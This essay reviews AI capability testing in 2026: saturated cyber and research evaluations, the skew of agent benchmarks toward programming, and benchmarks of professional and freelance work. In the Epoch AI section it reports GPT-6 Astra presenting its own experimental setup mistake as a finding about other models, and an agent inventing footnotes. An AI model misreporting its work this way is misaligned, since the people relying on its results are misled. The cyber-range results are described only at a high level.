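A safety test is reassuring only if the model fails it and the test is easier than causing the harm, because a model that fails a harder test could still be dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic both apply stronger safeguards when their tests show higher risk. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 models as "High" risk for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, but not for AI self-improvement.

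Public benchmarks have become too easy in some fields. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) quotes David Slater, a founder of the security firm Armadin, whose AI agents beat every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 his team regarded those tests as "totally saturated".

Anthropic's safety policy called for stronger precautions if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Earlier models had failed enough of the company's own tests for automated AI research to rule this out. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, so they were no longer enough to rule it out. The company instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do the job, and they said no.

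The survey had some advantages over a test, because the researchers knew the job well and could consider parts of it that are hard to mark automatically, such as deciding what to study. But they worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and outsiders can't repeat their judgement as they could a test. A "no" also doesn't show how close the model is to a "yes". Experiments that measure how much AI helps people with real work could provide better evidence, but they can take months, and by then a newer model may be out. METR's October review of internal evidence has since made Anthropic's judgement less dependent on its own staff.

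The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release, reported a similar experience in December. It builds simulated company networks for models to break into. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results on the hardest of these networks, which has stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

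Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Zero Energy took five months to build. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected the test to last much longer.

The results don't show that the models could break into a well-defended real company, because the institute switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such work and nobody was monitoring the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. But the institute regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a model that always passes might be able to do much more. The institute also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded where it failed with more time or different instructions.

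### Was partial progress visible?

Other tests show that this ability had been growing for months, though Zero Energy's pass-or-fail results suggest that it appeared all at once. The AI Security Institute's older network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the average number of steps each model completes, so models that never finish can still show improvement.

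In spring 2026, the two leading models averaged about 22 of the 32 steps, according to The Decoder. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack. In later tests by the AI Security Institute, a newer version of it finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The Decoder reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on this network. The same model failed every attempt on Zero Energy, which is harder.

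We can also compare GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on tests by Irregular, a firm that examines AI models' cybersecurity skills. Its FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware, with tasks in four difficulty bands. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results, shown next to those for Zero Energy.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
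| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 27% | 59% |

On CyScenarioBench and the first three FrontierCyber bands, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 2 to 4.5 times as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which could already do some of the work. On Zero Energy, the score rose from 0% to 100%. Zero Energy is in effect a benchmark with one item, so its score can move across the whole scale between two models, as it can on the benchmark whose items all had the same difficulty.

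Irregular's difficulty bands are an imperfect scale. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that Irregular estimates difficulty before each run and adjusts the estimate afterwards, using solutions and partial progress. Scores in the elite band can still rise, but they don't yet separate these two models.

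The AI Security Institute also has a collection of short cybersecurity tasks at four levels, from tasks for people with little security experience to tasks for experts with ten years or more. Only eight of the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons over time are at the expert level. To track the strongest models, it therefore has few tasks that are harder than the lower levels but easier than a whole network like Zero Energy.

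Counting completed steps on a network would help, but the institute warns that such counts don't show why a model gets stuck. The model may lack a particular security skill or be unable to sustain a long plan. Steps are also harder to define in advance on a network like Zero Energy, where nobody has built in a route for the model to follow.

Both Astra models passed every completed run, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Constantin reports that it needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to succeed, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The next version of Zero Energy will have separate tests that start outside and inside the network. A future model that can move around inside the network but can't break in would then fail the first test and pass the second.

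## Which kinds of work are measured most, and which hardly at all?

Dozens of benchmarks test programming and hacking, but hardly any test whether an AI model can manage people. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford measured this imbalance in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), which compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the work people do in the United States. They used O\*NET, a US government database that sorts 1,016 occupations into 23 job families and lists 41 general work activities, such as getting information, that occur in many jobs.

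1. They collected benchmarks in which an agent works step by step in an environment such as a web browser, and in which at least some tasks resemble real work. These contain 72,342 tasks.
2. They drew a sample of 10,288 tasks. From large benchmarks they took five at a time, and stopped when new tasks added almost no new kinds of work.
3. GPT-5 read each task and listed the occupations and activities it involves. A task to write a sorting program, for example, belongs to the occupation of programmer and the activity "working with computers".
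4. People checked a sample of 90 tasks and agreed with about 90% of the model's choices.

Together the benchmarks cover 56.5% of O\*NET's fields of work and 85.4% of its activities. GDPval, the broadest, covers 47.8% of the fields and 58.5% of the activities. Every field figure in the paper is a multiple of 1/23, so the 56.5% almost certainly means 13 of the 23 job families, and GDPval's 47.8% means 11. Some accounts instead describe the 56.5% as a share of work activities.

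Even this overstates the benchmarks' coverage, because a job family counts as covered if a single task matches it. GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, also counts as covering 11 families, although it is not a test of 11 professions.

### How much testing each field gets

Benchmark tasks are concentrated in computing and mathematics. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, counts 8,622 matches in this field, or about 45% of the total. Wang and colleagues put the field at 7.6% of US employment. The summary's figure of 5.2 million workers would be closer to 3%, but both shares are far below 45%.

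A second survey, Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, counts the occupations that benchmarks cover. Mercor sells expert-made data to AI developers. The survey includes 29 public agent benchmarks that aren't yet saturated, and treats an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more benchmark prompts. By this rule, the benchmarks cover 208 of 923 occupations. They cover only 924 of 18,797 work tasks, or 5%.

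| Job family | Share of benchmark tasks (Wang and colleagues) | Occupations covered (Mercor) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | about 45% | 29 of 36 |
| Office and administrative support | about 17% | 21 of 51 |
| Management | 1.4% | 21 of 56 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 19 of 56 |
| Legal | 0.3% | 5 of 7 |

Law is near the top of one column and at the bottom of the other. It has only seven occupations, so a few prompts can cover most of them. Mercor's map also includes benchmarks that Mercor made itself. One of these has 160 legal tasks and isn't among the 43 benchmarks in the academic study.

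Benchmarks mostly leave out physical work, as expected for tests of software. The low figures for management, law and engineering are more surprising, since Wang and colleagues classify between 70% and 88% of the work in these fields as digital.

Benchmarks cover work activities just as unevenly. Their tasks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of US work when weighted by their importance in each job. Few tasks require dealing with other people. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorted 452 public benchmarks by activity and found none for 17 of the 41 activities, all physical or managerial. Some of the activities it counts as covered are only loosely related to the tests. For example, many of the 21 benchmarks it lists under "assisting and caring for others" are versions of MMLU, a set of exam questions that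 doesn't test whether a model can look after anyone.

### Why is there so much programming?

Wang and colleagues attribute this imbalance to convenience. Benchmark makers prefer tasks that they can describe in a few sentences and check with a program, and software work offers such tasks. Management is harder to measure. The results of reorganising a department, for example, may take a year to appear, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the change.

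Office work fits this explanation too, because a program can often check the final state of a database or a spreadsheet. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses a benchmark of 516 support requests from businesses such as hotels and insurers, in which an agent passes only if the company's records end up exactly as they should. This check is easy to run but crude, because an agent fails if it makes the right decision but enters it in a nonstandard form.

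Money may be another cause. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) predicts that AI companies will put more effort into coding than into writing, partly because the US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, compared with 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay gives software a payroll about nine times as large. But payroll alone can't explain the pattern, because American managers earn a combined $1.3 trillion a year, more than twice as much as everyone in computing and mathematics. Companies presumably care more about how much of the work they can currently sell a model to do.

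Kan, Megalaa and colleagues chose the fields in their GDPx benchmark for their commercial value. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), they call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or by O\*NET's categories. They argue that many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their 206 tasks come from 14 specialised data suppliers. The fields include AI alignment and AI that improves itself, which matter most to AI companies.

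The third explanation is that AI researchers build most benchmarks and choose work they understand. They know programming well, and public code gives them thousands of real tasks with tests attached. A hospital administrator might choose different tasks, but wouldn't usually know how to build a benchmark.

Programming fits all three explanations, so its dominance can't tell us which is right. Cases in which they disagree are more useful:

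- Puzzle games are easy to grade and familiar to researchers, but few companies would pay an AI to play them. Benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 exist anyway, so commercial demand isn't necessary.
- AI researchers know the work of planning research as well as anyone, and AI companies badly want to automate it. It is hard to grade, and tests of it are still rare. This suggests that grading matters more than familiarity.
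- Tax, law and finance are well paid but often require judgement. Data companies have begun to build tests there despite the difficulty. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), for instance, has 50 tax cases with 1,789 files, in which an agent has to notice problems that the client didn't mention.

Following benchmarks over time would give better evidence. If the convenience explanation is right, academics would soon publish many more legal benchmarks once there was a cheap and reliable way to grade legal memos. If the commercial explanation is right, company-funded benchmarks will follow AI sales into new fields while academic ones lag behind. To test the effect of makers' backgrounds, a funder could give equal budgets to teams of programmers and teams of other professionals, then compare the benchmarks they build. No study has done any of this. On present evidence, ease of grading best explains the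 older academic benchmarks, and money best explains the recent spread into finance and law. Makers' backgrounds probably matter less once someone pays for outside experts.

### Three attempts to cover other work

OpenAI introduced GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI followed with the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), and Mercor released *APEX-Agents* in January 2026 (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026).

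| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP | 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork | Investment banking, management consulting and corporate law |
| Origin of the tasks | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average, who based them on their own work | Finished projects from freelancers | Bankers, consultants and lawyers, who wrote them for 33 simulated workplaces |
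| Number of tasks | 220 public ones | 240 | 480 |
| Grading | Experts compare the result with a professional's, without knowing which is which | People decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's | An AI judge checks a list of criteria, all of which the agent must meet |
| Best result at release | Close to experts' quality | 2.5% | 24.0% |

GDPval was the first to stop being useful for measuring how far AI is from matching people. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts by February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them. Scores can still rise, because work of equal quality wins only about half the comparisons, but above that point they show how often judges prefer the AI's work. Epoch AI noted that AI's economic effects remained muted despite these results.

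The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen to 15.8% by July 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved that score, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Part of the rise comes from the harness, because the newer models also had larger budgets, of $50 or $150 per project instead of $30, and a second agent that criticised each draft.

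Progress on APEX-Agents is harder to track over time. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) warns that its results aren't directly comparable with the public leaderboard, which uses maximum reasoning effort and a newer version of the simulated software. Scores also stay low because an agent must meet every criterion, so missing one fails the whole task, just as one mistake ruins a task with many steps.

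### Why did GDPval fill up so much sooner?

GDPval covers many office professions, whose work is often delivered as documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index also includes 3D models, architectural plans, animation and audio. To produce these, an agent has to operate specialised software and notice what looks or sounds wrong. In one project, it has to make a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, along with realistic pictures of the ring in two colours of gold.

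In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reviewers found poor quality in 45.6% of the early agents' failed projects and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. The agents' successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, which again suggests that the type of product matters.

Length is a less likely explanation, although the projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. Within the Remote Labor Index, AI models do no worse on projects that take people longer. Models still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they can produce some artwork and code in minutes that would take a person hours. A measure like METR's time horizon would therefore not be useful here.

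The makers started with 550 projects and removed those that were incomplete, hard to reproduce or of poor quality, so the low scores don't come from adversarial filtering either. But even this benchmark excludes work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring and customer service, which is the kind of activity other benchmarks neglect most.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index may also rise quickly. The best score went from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, and if scores follow a logistic curve, another gain in ability of the same size would raise it to about 58%. This estimate is rough, because part of the first gain came from better harnesses and larger budgets, and the remaining projects may need quite different skills.

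Grading is the main practical obstacle to more benchmarks like this. Three trained people judge every result, and their majority verdicts are consistent 94.4% of the time. To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on older models. The AI judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times the true figure, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice that the model itself was crude.

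The AI judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it could help compare models cheaply, but it could not establish how much freelance work they can do. APEX-Agents gives its judge specific criteria, which should make grading easier, but its makers would still need to check the judge against human graders whenever a new generation of models appears.

### Testing AI on the testers' own jobs

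Epoch AI tests AI on its own staff's work, which requires neither automatic grading nor outside judges. In the first test, in February 2026, researcher Anson Ho tried to hand three tasks to AI: rebuilding an interactive economic model, writing an article and publishing one. AI failed all three. The publishing agent copied the article's text correctly but invented the footnotes.

The larger test in October used 11 tasks. The leaders' results met an average of 65% of the requirements for an employee's work, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it. As Hong and colleagues point out, the 65% average doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the work.

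The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models instead of a mistake in its own setup. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

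Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, also fell short of the employee standard in Hong's tests. The index ranks models against one another, so a high rank doesn't show that a model's work is good enough for an employer to use. A model that improves from meeting 65% of the requirements to meeting 90% can still leave mistakes for someone to find and fix.

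Eleven tasks from one research organisation can't represent office work in general. Epoch AI also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and staff now partly automate it. Removing the task lowers the average score, as dropping questions did for CritPt v2. If all tasks count equally, adding the chart task back at 100% would raise the average from 65% to about 68%. The gap between the scores with and without dropped tasks will grow each time Epoch AI removes another task that models have mastered.

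### Are hard-to-grade tasks improving too?

Todd (December 2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that AI is also improving at work that is harder to check, and thinks it is only a couple of years behind on such work. These results might suggest that AI is advancing only where a program can check the answer, but Todd says people who hold that view confuse being worse at something with not improving at it.

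The essay draws its evidence from several fields. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had experts score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and compares AI models' scores with theirs. If the trend since 2023 continues, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028. A benchmark of research taste measures how efficiently a model chooses experiments, and progress on it sped up around the start of 2026. In March, GPT-5.4 completed none of a set of realistic legal tasks from the company Harvey, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16% of them.

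Todd also gives two reasons to expect such progress. How easily an answer can be checked is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer. Skills learned on checkable tasks also carry over to others. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

The Remote Labor Index supports Todd's case because its best score rose sixfold in under a year, even though people judge whole projects. Epoch AI's results show that models fall short now, which doesn't refute Todd's claim about how fast they are improving. The same is true of Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), which answers no based on early evidence, and of METR's finding that none of the AI-designed tests were useful.

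However, Todd's examples also have a selection problem, since each benchmark exists because someone found a way to turn judgement into a score. Agreeing with experts about an argument is easier to measure than producing a good new one, and may be easier to do. Todd notes that spending on legal AI roughly tripled in 2026 and that partly AI-written books now earn about 10% of book revenue. These sales figures don't solve the problem, because people may buy a product for its low price or without knowing how it was made.

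The forecast for 2028 also depends on extending a score curve, which is risky if the remaining arguments are harder to judge than the earlier ones. Todd makes a strong case that AI is improving at hard-to-grade work. His claim that the gaps will close within a few years is less certain, especially for activities such as running a team, which have hardly any scores to extrapolate from. Epoch AI could test this well by giving the same 11 tasks to new models every few months, including the tasks that models have already mastered.
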